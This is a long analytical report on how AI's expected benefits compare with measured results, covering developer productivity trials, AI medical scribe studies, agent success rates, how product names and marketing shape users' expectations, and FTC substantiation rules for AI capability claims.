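| Measured time | 119 |

The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Their own task-by-task records showed that it had increased their time by 19%. The confidence interval for that increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been tiny. But even a 2% increase is far from a 20% saving, so the evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down.

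Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The developers knew their code extremely well, and the projects were large, with strict standards. Becker and colleagues don't conclude that AI slows down programmers in general, or that later models would slow down the developers they studied.

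People can also underestimate a gain. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an earlier trial in which programmers were asked to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Becker and colleagues consider this task unrepresentative because the programmers could see the tests their code had to pass and the model had probably been trained on many similar programs.

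### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits needed an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect.

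METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%, whereas the saving over all ten would be 27%.

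Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they tended to abandon the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

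A developer's refusal to work without AI shows that they expect to gain from it or enjoy using it, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain. The developers in the first trial had also expected to gain. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber, which could describe comfort as much as speed. It seems reasonable to conclude, as METR does, that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

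METR is considering several other designs. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to accept the restriction. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it could put off even more developers, and differences between people would make the result less precise. The shop can run its test more easily because it can have its employees take requests in the order they arrive.

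### Self-reported gains

Surveys give much larger numbers. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, or needing two-thirds less time. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

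METR asked about value because AI can speed up work that matters little. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but without AI, they might sensibly not have built it at all. Counting the whole time difference as a gain would overstate the benefit.

The survey covered different people and newer tools than the first trial, and it asked about all their work, so the two results can both be right. But there are reasons to doubt the survey's figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. An advertising ruling on Microsoft's Copilot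 depended on the same difference between perceived and measured productivity.

Another way to measure a product's help is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write code produced by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced code estimated to take more than 24 hours to write without AI, up from 2% a year earlier.

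No engineer could do that alone, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI or some other help must account for part of it. But the estimates may be wrong, since the highest of the three for the typical code change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper bound on time saved because the engineers would have written less or different code without AI. The analysis also has no comparison group.

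### Five minutes per patient

Medicine has better trials, because hospital computers record how long doctors spend on each note. AI scribes listen to a doctor's conversation with a patient and draft the note, which the doctor checks and edits. Lobentanzer quotes Microsoft's claim that its scribe, DAX Copilot, led to "5 minutes saved per clinician per encounter on average".

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The researchers randomly gave 238 physicians access to DAX, to a rival scribe called Nabla, or to neither. The last row of the table shows the average saving divided by the share of visits in which physicians used the scribe.

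| | Nabla | DAX |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in which physicians used it | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| Change in time per note, compared with no scribe | −9.5% | −1.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | −17.2% to −1.8% | −9.4% to +5.9% |
| Average saving per note | 23 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Implied saving per visit with the scribe | 78 seconds | 15 seconds |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that time per note in the trial fell by 41 seconds in the Nabla group and by 18 seconds in the group with no scribe, a difference of 23 seconds. Without the comparison group, Nabla could have advertised a saving of 41 seconds. The press release describes the reduction with Nabla as "9.5% larger" than without a scribe, but 9.5% is the difference in note time, and the reduction was more than twice as large. The 5-second saving for DAX comes from eMarketer's account of the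 trial, *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*.

Low use explains only part of the gap between Microsoft's claim and the trial. Even if the true effect of DAX were at the favourable end of its interval, it would save about 25 seconds per note, or roughly 75 seconds per visit in which a physician used it. The same calculation for Nabla gives just over two and a half minutes. These figures apply only to visits for which physicians chose to use a scribe, and a scribe might help less in the others.

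Before the trial, physicians in the Nabla group spent an average of 4 minutes and 30 seconds on a note, so even a scribe whose notes were perfect and needed no checking could not have saved them an average of five minutes per note.

Microsoft's claim could still be true, because it refers to time per encounter, which can include more than writing the note, whereas the trial measured only time in the note. The two can change by very different amounts. In the simulated consultations reported in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut the share of time that doctors spent on documentation from 36.3% to 11.2%, but the consultations did not become significantly shorter. A doctor who stops typing may listen for longer, which benefits the patient but doesn't let the clinic book an extra appointment.

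In the UCLA trial, the interval for DAX includes a saving almost as large as the one measured for Nabla, so the trial doesn't show that Nabla works and DAX doesn't. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports a difference of 7.8% in a direct comparison of the two, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5%. *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duke University trial in which 160 clinicians tried two unnamed products in turn. It found a difference of about three minutes a day.

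Physicians in both UCLA scribe groups also reported less burnout and a lighter workload than those with no scribe. The physicians knew which group they were in, so their hopes for the tool could explain some of the difference, but reduced strain would still benefit a hospital even if notes took just as long. Physicians using either scribe reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors. The measured time includes the time they spent correcting drafts but doesn't reflect any harm from errors they missed.

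#### Larger and longer studies

A second randomised trial gave 66 clinicians a scribe called Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a saving of 0.36 hours a day, or about 22 minutes, averaged over everyone with access. Clinicians used the tool for 38% of their notes. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* gives the saving as 30 minutes, so a hospital quoting this trial should check which figure it is using.

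Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who had received an AI scribe with 6,772 who had not, at five US medical centres, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*. Access to the scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled appointments. For clinicians who used it in at least half of their visits, the reduction was 27 minutes. If each appointment lasts half an hour, eight hours holds 16 appointments, so the reduction is one minute per patient overall and 1.7 minutes for the frequent users. A saving of five minutes per patient would total 80 minutes over the same eight hours.

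Most of these clinicians had volunteered for the scribe, and those who benefit most are likely to use it most, so a reluctant colleague may not save the same 27 minutes. Clinicians with a scribe also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which Rotenstein and colleagues estimate brought in $167 a month. A hospital can compare that amount with the licence fee.

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026), in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, found a far larger effect in a hospital network that gave its physicians access to Abridge at different times. Access raised the amount of work physicians billed each month by about 20%, with five or six more visits and a shift towards complex cases, for which physicians can charge more.

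The extra visits probably explain only a small part of the 20%. A clinician in Rotenstein's study saw about 28 patients a week, or 120 a month, and at that volume five or six more visits would be an increase of less than 5%. Much of the rest would have to come from more complex visits. Aslim and colleagues argue that the scribe's fuller notes captured care that physicians really gave. They may be right, but a fuller note can also justify a higher charge for the same visit, and billing data can't easily separate the two. The distinction makes little difference to the hospital's finances, but it matters a lot to the patient or insurer who pays the bill.

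The effect of a scribe may also depend on the setting. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, Preiksaitis (2026) found that emergency physicians spent 72.6 seconds less on documentation per patient when they used DAX Copilot. The physicians decided when to use it, so the patients they saw with it may have differed from those they saw without it.

Meta-analyses haven't settled whether AI reduces documentation work. *Beyond Time Saved* cites one of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but most of the studies were of low quality and their results varied widely. In another, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (August 2026), the interval for time saved on documentation includes zero.

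#### What doctors notice

*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares physicians' impressions with computer records at the University of California, San Francisco. Of 252 physicians with a scribe, 86.5% thought it had reduced their documentation time. The average time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour, although there was no control group to show how much it would have fallen without the scribes. The physicians who reported the largest savings were not reliably the ones whose documentation time fell the most.

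The physicians' error differs from the one METR found, though Lobentanzer treats them as the same. METR's developers were wrong about whether AI had saved them time, while the physicians were right as a group but wrong about their individual savings. A hospital could learn something from the physicians' average answer, but shouldn't use individual answers to decide who keeps an AI licence.

Differences in units can make gaps between measured and reported time savings look wider than they are. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, computer records showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or more than an hour in a five-day week, while most participants reported in a survey that they saved hours a week. The survey also included people who rarely used the scribe, and it asked about time spent on records outside clinic hours rather than time spent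 on notes.

### From selected cases to a general rule

Lobentanzer concludes that expectations for AI agents "systematically" exceed results because people use the tools less than planned, spend time checking the output, and measure something other than what the vendor promised. It makes sense for buyers to look for these problems, but it is harder to say whether the gap is systematic, because the review doesn't describe a search that would have found successes as readily as disappointments.

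The review's own examples are more mixed than its conclusion. The programmers who wrote a web server gained more than they thought, and 5,172 customer-service workers became 15% more productive with an AI assistant. Two of the disappointing cases, a hospital model that predicts sepsis and IBM's Watson for Oncology, were not agents that carry out tasks. The review also attributes the slowdown in METR's study to time spent reviewing and fixing AI-written code, but Becker and colleagues were less definite and found five contributing factors.

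*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws on a systematic search for research papers on evaluating agents. Of the 84 papers selected, 83% measured technical performance, 30% measured human factors such as trust and usability, and only 15% measured both. 5% followed a system over time.

Some of these figures conflict with others that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues report. They say 96% of the academic papers and 87% of the industry papers used technical measures. The overall share must lie between those two, so it can't be 83% unless some papers belong to neither group. The 30% for human factors has the same problem, since the two groups' shares are 34% and 57%. The broad finding, that most papers measure technical performance and few measure its effect on people, would probably still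 hold if the figures were corrected.

The paper then describes products that failed in use. McDonald's ended a trial of AI ordering after mistakes that included adding 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order, and a chatbot at the delivery company DPD swore at a customer. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues present such cases as systems that did well on technical tests and then disappointed, but they give only general ranges for retail agents, not test scores for either product. Because they chose cases that had failed, their examples can't show how often products fail.

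To support a general rule, someone would have to collect vendors' claims before knowing how the products had performed, such as all the time savings advertised for AI scribes in 2025, and then test every product or a random sample. Until then, the two reviews support the narrower conclusion that a high test score or a confident forecast can't replace measuring the benefit.

### OpenAI's count of its agents' failures

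Companies rarely publish how often their own AI fails at their own work, but OpenAI did so in its November 2026 report on its research agents. The report gave a 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks, meaning that more than half failed or needed help, and a 25% rate for complex code that runs models.

A success rate isn't a time saving, but it can be turned into a rough one. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes c minutes. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time saved is then:

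time saved = pT − c

If an agent succeeds at a three-hour task 46% of the time, and instructing it and checking its work takes half an hour, it saves an average of 0.46 × 180 − 30, or about 53 minutes. At a success rate of 25%, it saves only 15 minutes. If instructing and checking took an hour and a half, using the agent would waste time at either rate. The formula also assumes that the person notices every failure and that failed work is useless. A half-finished solution might save some time, while an error that nobody catches could waste days.

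Human help also affects the calculation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI report, from September, in which more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. An intervention might be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of the human time they took. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that success rates generally rose between January and July.

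The Rundown AI points out that the September charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, excluding the unclear ones would give a success rate of 50%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since January 2025, but they also had more computing power by then. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

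## How marketing shapes what users expect

People form beliefs about a product before they use it, based on its name, its advertisements and the way it talks. The developers and physicians who misjudged how much time AI had saved them had at least used it, but someone new to the refund agent has only the vendor's message to go on. If that message leads the user to expect too much of the agent, they may check its work less and miss a mistake that causes harm.

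Surveys usually measure only what users expect, because that is easy to ask about. Misplaced reliance is behaviour, such as accepting wrong output or redoing work that was right. High expectations do no harm if the product meets them, and a busy employee may approve everything an agent proposes without thinking highly of the agent.

### What drivers infer from a name

Some of the best evidence on names comes from cars. A Level 2 driver-assistance system controls speed and steering together, but the driver must keep watching the road. *What's in a name?* describes a 2018 telephone survey in which 2,005 US drivers each answered questions about two such systems, chosen at random from five.

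*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports a survey in which 48% of drivers asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. For names such as "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist", the figure was 33% or lower. About 800 drivers answered for each name, so the gap is too large to be chance. The interviewers didn't mention the carmakers, but some drivers had surely heard of Tesla's Autopilot, so its reputation may explain part of the gap.

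A product's name can also lead people to expect too little of it. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road. Most drivers who heard only the name expected it to do less.

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), 90 people drove the same car on a freeway for about 35 minutes. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits. Both versions gave the same basic safety information, and all but two drivers understood that they had to pay attention throughout.

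| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Drivers who took over 5 seconds to retake the wheel when the system unexpectedly handed back control | 6% | 23% |
| Drivers who thought the name made the system sound too capable | 11% | 42% |

Before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the car would avoid a collision in all eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the road. The materials clearly changed what drivers believed, but their effect on safety is less certain. The instructions allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel, so doing so wasn't misuse. Singer and Jenness counted a response as slow if it took more than four seconds, and by that standard the two groups did not differ significantly. The groups' materials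 also differed in both name and emphasis, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the name alone.

The drivers had also received different training. Some read a printed guide, some watched a video, and some got a demonstration on the road. The demonstration hardly changed drivers' answers about what the car could do, but it apparently made them rely on the car more. Those who got it kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the guide and 49% for the video, and they were the least likely to retake the wheel within four seconds.

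Driving the car didn't correct the false beliefs. The two groups became more alike only because the DriveAssist drivers grew more confident. The share who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. After half an hour without trouble, they seem to have concluded that the car could handle most things.

Longer experience may have a different effect. Singer and Jenness describe a simulator study in which 51 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, on three trips over six weeks. Those given an exaggerated description of the system began with high trust and ended with the lowest of any group. Another study traced the effects of a message through to crashes, though only in a simulator. Drivers who read material that promoted trust looked away from the road for longer and were more likely to crash when the car needed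 them to take over.

Owners' attitudes depend on more than a system's name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. The public had inferred less capability from the name "Super Cruise" than from "Autopilot", but Cadillac's commercials for the system showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age and sex, so the survey can't separate the effects of advertising, design and the kind of person who buys each car.

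### Expecting help from an AI that does nothing

Telling people that an AI will help them can raise their expectations even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) gave 369 people word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them. People who believed this expected to do better, but they made about as many errors as the others. In a second experiment, with 100 people, participants also thought afterwards that they had done better with the supposed AI, but again their error rate had not changed.

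Newer work has also found the effect on expectations. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, the researchers told them that an AI was predicting and smoothing the cursor's movements, and in another that an AI was using signals from a sensor under their left hand.

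| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Expectations rose by two points on a seven-point scale, while measured performance changed by about 1%, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment had 28 students, so it could have missed a small real effect. In interviews, students described the "predictive" mouse as smoother, faster and more intuitive, and none suspected a trick. A manufacturer could therefore collect sincere testimonials like these for a mouse that contains no AI.

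Both studies used simple tasks and a fake product, so they can't show how much of people's satisfaction with a working chatbot comes from their expectations.

### Toddlers, professionals and companions

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues told people that a travel-planning chatbot was modelled on a particular kind of person, such as a toddler or a trained professional. Hidden human operators wrote the chatbot's replies without knowing which description each participant had read.

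| Average rating out of 5 | Described as less competent | Described as more competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ease of use | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Ease of use afterwards | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Intention to keep using it | 4.3 | 3.4 |

People who read humbler descriptions of the chatbot rated it higher than people who read grander ones. One explanation is that people judge a product against what they expected. However, both groups found the chatbot easier to use than they had expected, so those who read the grander descriptions seem to have been less pleasantly surprised rather than disappointed overall. In another experiment, descriptions that suggested competence made people keener to try the chatbot. A company that wants many new customers might therefore choose a different description from one that wants to keep its existing customers.

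No one seems to have directly repeated this study with a current chatbot. The result might not hold now, since many people have used a chatbot and no longer rely on a metaphor to guess what it can do.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 people either no video or a short one that presented today's language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe the models had abilities such as remembering things or having intentions. The effect appeared again nine months later in a new sample of 604 people.

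The second sample also answered two-choice factual questions with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. On average, participants gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The companion video had changed their beliefs about AI but not how much they relied on it.

Participants in every group relied on Theta far too much. Half of its answers were wrong, and participants agreed with about 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones. That implies they got about 45% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory, so participants had little way to judge an answer except by whether Theta contradicted itself. When it did, agreement fell from 85% to 62%. Agreement fell more, from 87% to 57%, among participants who had seen the machine video.

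People's trust in AI appears to depend more on how capable it seems than on how friendly it seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising competence from the lowest to the highest level changed trust almost four times as much as the same step in warmth. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, found that people who saw AI as warm and competent also trusted it more. The causation could run in either direction, since people who trust AI may choose kinder metaphors.

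The wording of an answer affects reliance too. In earlier experiments reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people relied more on an AI that explained its answers and less on one that expressed uncertainty. A company can help users by making its AI sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI sounds confident even when it is wrong, as Theta often did, users can't tell from its tone which answers to check.

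### Agents that surprise people both ways

Users of AI agents have to guess what the product will do as well as what it knows. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed the advertised uses of 102 products sold as AI agents. They then watched 31 people try two of them, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants often used chatbots but had never used an agent. They used the agents to plan a holiday, make slides or work out how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

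Some participants expected too little of their agent. One assumed it would need source material for the slides and was delighted when it did the research itself. Others gave it only the first step of a task, which it treated as the whole job. There were also participants who expected more than their agent could do. Operator couldn't make slides on its own, so it asked people to sign in to Google Slides, and one person complained that it was "throwing the job back".

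Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and some people blamed their own computer or lack of skill. Many still rated the agents highly. Manus averaged 91 out of 100 for usability on the slide task, and Operator averaged 89 on the holiday task. A company that relied on satisfaction scores could miss failures like these, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

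The tasks were deliberately easy, and both products have changed since. Newer agents probably fail less often, but a clear error message would still help people who can't tell a failure from a delay.

### When "AI" puts buyers off

The AI label raised expectations of a mouse, but it can also make people less willing to buy a product. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* describes experiments with more than 1,000 US adults across eight kinds of products and services. In one, two groups read descriptions of a television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less inclined to buy the television. The effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services.

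These two results are compatible, because someone may believe that an AI would manage their savings well and still not want it to. The researchers attribute the drop to lower emotional trust.

The experiments measured intentions, and the label may matter less when people can judge the product itself. In *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers were willing to pay more for games designed by AI than for games designed by people. Telling them no human was involved made no detectable difference. A company also can't safely solve the problem by keeping quiet about its AI, since consumers in the earlier *AI-washing* study punished firms that denied using it.

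*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are typically more open to using it. They were more likely to find AI magical, though they did not have a higher opinion of its abilities. The customers most attracted to an AI product may therefore be the least able to spot its mistakes.

### Whether warnings work

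General warnings often fail to lower users' expectations of AI. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told half of their 64 participants that an AI was unreliable and had worsened people's performance. These participants still expected to do better with it on a letter-recognition task. A second study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Participants may have doubted that researchers would test an AI that made people perform worse.

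Labels that only disclose the use of AI have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), such a label didn't make messages less persuasive. This is not very surprising, because the label gives readers no reason to think the message is wrong.

Chen and colleagues' machine video worked better, perhaps because it explained how language models produce text. But people who watched it still accepted more than half of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself.

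People also forget warnings about problems they never encounter. Singer and Jenness describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the system's limits they had learned about in training unless they encountered them on the road.

A warning at the moment of risk avoids this problem. Some cars remind drivers to pay attention, and Autopilot and Super Cruise also lock out drivers who keep ignoring the reminders. Most drivers who had received reminders told IIHS the reminders were helpful. About 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had switched off and would not restart, although some had confused a brief pause with a lockout. Users of these two systems were the most comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Lockouts may well prevent dangerous behaviour, but they evidently don't correct the belief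 behind it, and the survey did not measure whether they reduce crashes.

A company can also change the name. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that "Autopilot" was misleading, and its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla has stopped using the term in its California marketing. The IIHS survey is worth repeating among new Tesla owners to see whether their beliefs have changed.

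### A test a company can run

A vendor that sells the refund agent to shops can check its own marketing before release. It shows the product page to 200 shop employees who have never used the agent and asks them to estimate, for each kind of request, how many out of 100 the agent would handle correctly without help. The vendor then compares their estimates with its test results. The employees' estimates below are invented.

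| Kind of request | Employees' average estimate | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 85 | 96 |
| Difficult case, such as a gift without an order number | 80 | 60 |
| Refund above $200 without an employee's approval | 70 | 0 |

For a shop where 4% of refund requests are difficult, the weighted average of the first two rows is 85 for the estimate and 95 for the result. The employees underrate the agent overall but overtrust it on the difficult requests, which most need checking.

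Each row calls for a different change. The vendor could publish the 96% figure so that employees stop redoing ordinary refunds. It could send refund requests for gifts without an order number to a person by default, which protects even users who never read a warning. If the product page says the agent "handles every refund", the vendor should remove that phrase, and the agent should say when it needs approval.

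The vendor also has to test how employees behave. It can give each employee 20 proposed refunds, five of them wrong, and show a new warning to a randomly chosen half of the employees. Suppose employees who don't see the warning approve three of the five wrong refunds and redo one of the 15 correct ones. Those who see it approve only one wrong refund but redo six correct ones.

Although the warning catches more wrong refunds, it can raise total costs because mistakes are rare in real work. Suppose five refunds in 1,000 are wrong, each costs $80 if it gets through, and redoing a correct one wastes the $4 that the agent would have saved. Without the warning, three wrong refunds get through and employees redo about 66 correct ones, which costs about $505 in total. With the warning, one wrong refund gets through and employees redo about 398 correct ones, which costs about $1,670. A warning that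 appears only on difficult cases would probably do better.

The vendor should repeat the test after employees have used the agent for a few weeks. The drivers in the AAA study became more confident after an uneventful trip, and employees may do the same after a run of correct refunds.

### Whether people expect too much of AI

Critics of AI hype have different complaints. Bender and Hanna (2025), in *The AI Con*, object to the term "AI" itself, which they regard as marketing. They describe language models as machines that extrude text without understanding it, and argue that hype helps companies devalue people's work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, has made real progress. They are harshest about predictive AI, such as software marketed as able to predict who will commit a crime or do well in a job.

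AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only imitate reasoning. But they have no bearing on whether hiring software can pick good employees, or on who gains when a company replaces its staff with AI.

Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end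 of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

This is good evidence that people underestimated the pace of progress. It doesn't show that they underestimate the products they use, since neither revenue nor a benchmark score measures how well a particular product works.

Drivers can make both mistakes at once. In a 2020 survey cited by Singer and Jenness, only 12% of Americans said they would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them in it. Two years later, more than half of the Super Cruise users in the IIHS survey were comfortable treating a car that can't drive itself as if it could. These were different groups of people, but a driver could easily distrust robotaxis in general and still trust the car they have commuted in for a year. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* similarly found that drivers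 came to prefer and trust more assistive technology over this period, while their comfort with robotaxis fell.

Even a spectacular and correct result can leave doubt about what the product can do for its users. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 of its agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's claim that it is correct.

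The dispute is over credit. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The theorem is true in either case, but if the agents started from someone else's idea, their success is weaker evidence that they can find such ideas themselves.

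## What evidence the law requires behind a capability claim

In the United States, a vendor that tells shops its refund agent "handles every refund" needs evidence for that claim before publishing it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC can enforce it without proving that the vendor meant to deceive.

### The US rule

The FTC first considers what an advertisement conveys to a reasonable person in its intended audience. Shop managers would probably take "handles every refund" to include gifts without an order number, regardless of what the vendor meant. A seller can also imply a claim. Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) gives the example of a financial company that calls its software "NeuralAdvisor". The name may count as a claim that the software uses AI, and a disclaimer in small print may not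 change that.

The claim must also be material, which means it is likely to affect the decision to buy. Troutman, a law firm, argues that AI claims are almost always material because surveys consistently show that the label makes people more willing to buy. In the Washington State University experiments, the label made people less willing to buy. A label that discourages buyers also affects their decision, so a seller that falsely denies using AI could be deceiving them too.

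Finally, the FTC looks at what evidence the seller had when it made the claim. A factual claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, so the seller needs that basis when it makes the claim. A seller that first tests its agent after the FTC contacts it has already broken the rule, even if the agent passes. Honestly believing the claim isn't a defence.

The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. If an advertisement mentions evidence, as in "tests show", the advertiser needs at least that evidence. If an advertisement mentions no evidence, the FTC, under a policy from 1984, weighs the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider adequate. Testing 200 refund requests is cheap, so the vendor could hardly cite cost as a reason not to do it. Claims about an agent that calculated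 medicine doses would need far stronger evidence.

A claim can lack evidence without being false. It is false when the facts contradict it, as when a product sold as AI contains none. According to The Washington Times (2024), the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which sold what it called a robot lawyer, never tested whether its output was equal to a human lawyer's. Without such testing, the claim would have been unsubstantiated even if the output had turned out to be excellent.

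Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers don't take it as fact, and it needs no evidence. "The friendliest refund agent on earth" is puffery, but "faster than your staff" is a factual claim because timing both could prove it false. "Graduate-level reasoning" is harder to classify. A developer could call it loose praise, but a buyer who sees it printed next to an exam score may well read it as a test result.

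### The FTC's cases since 2024

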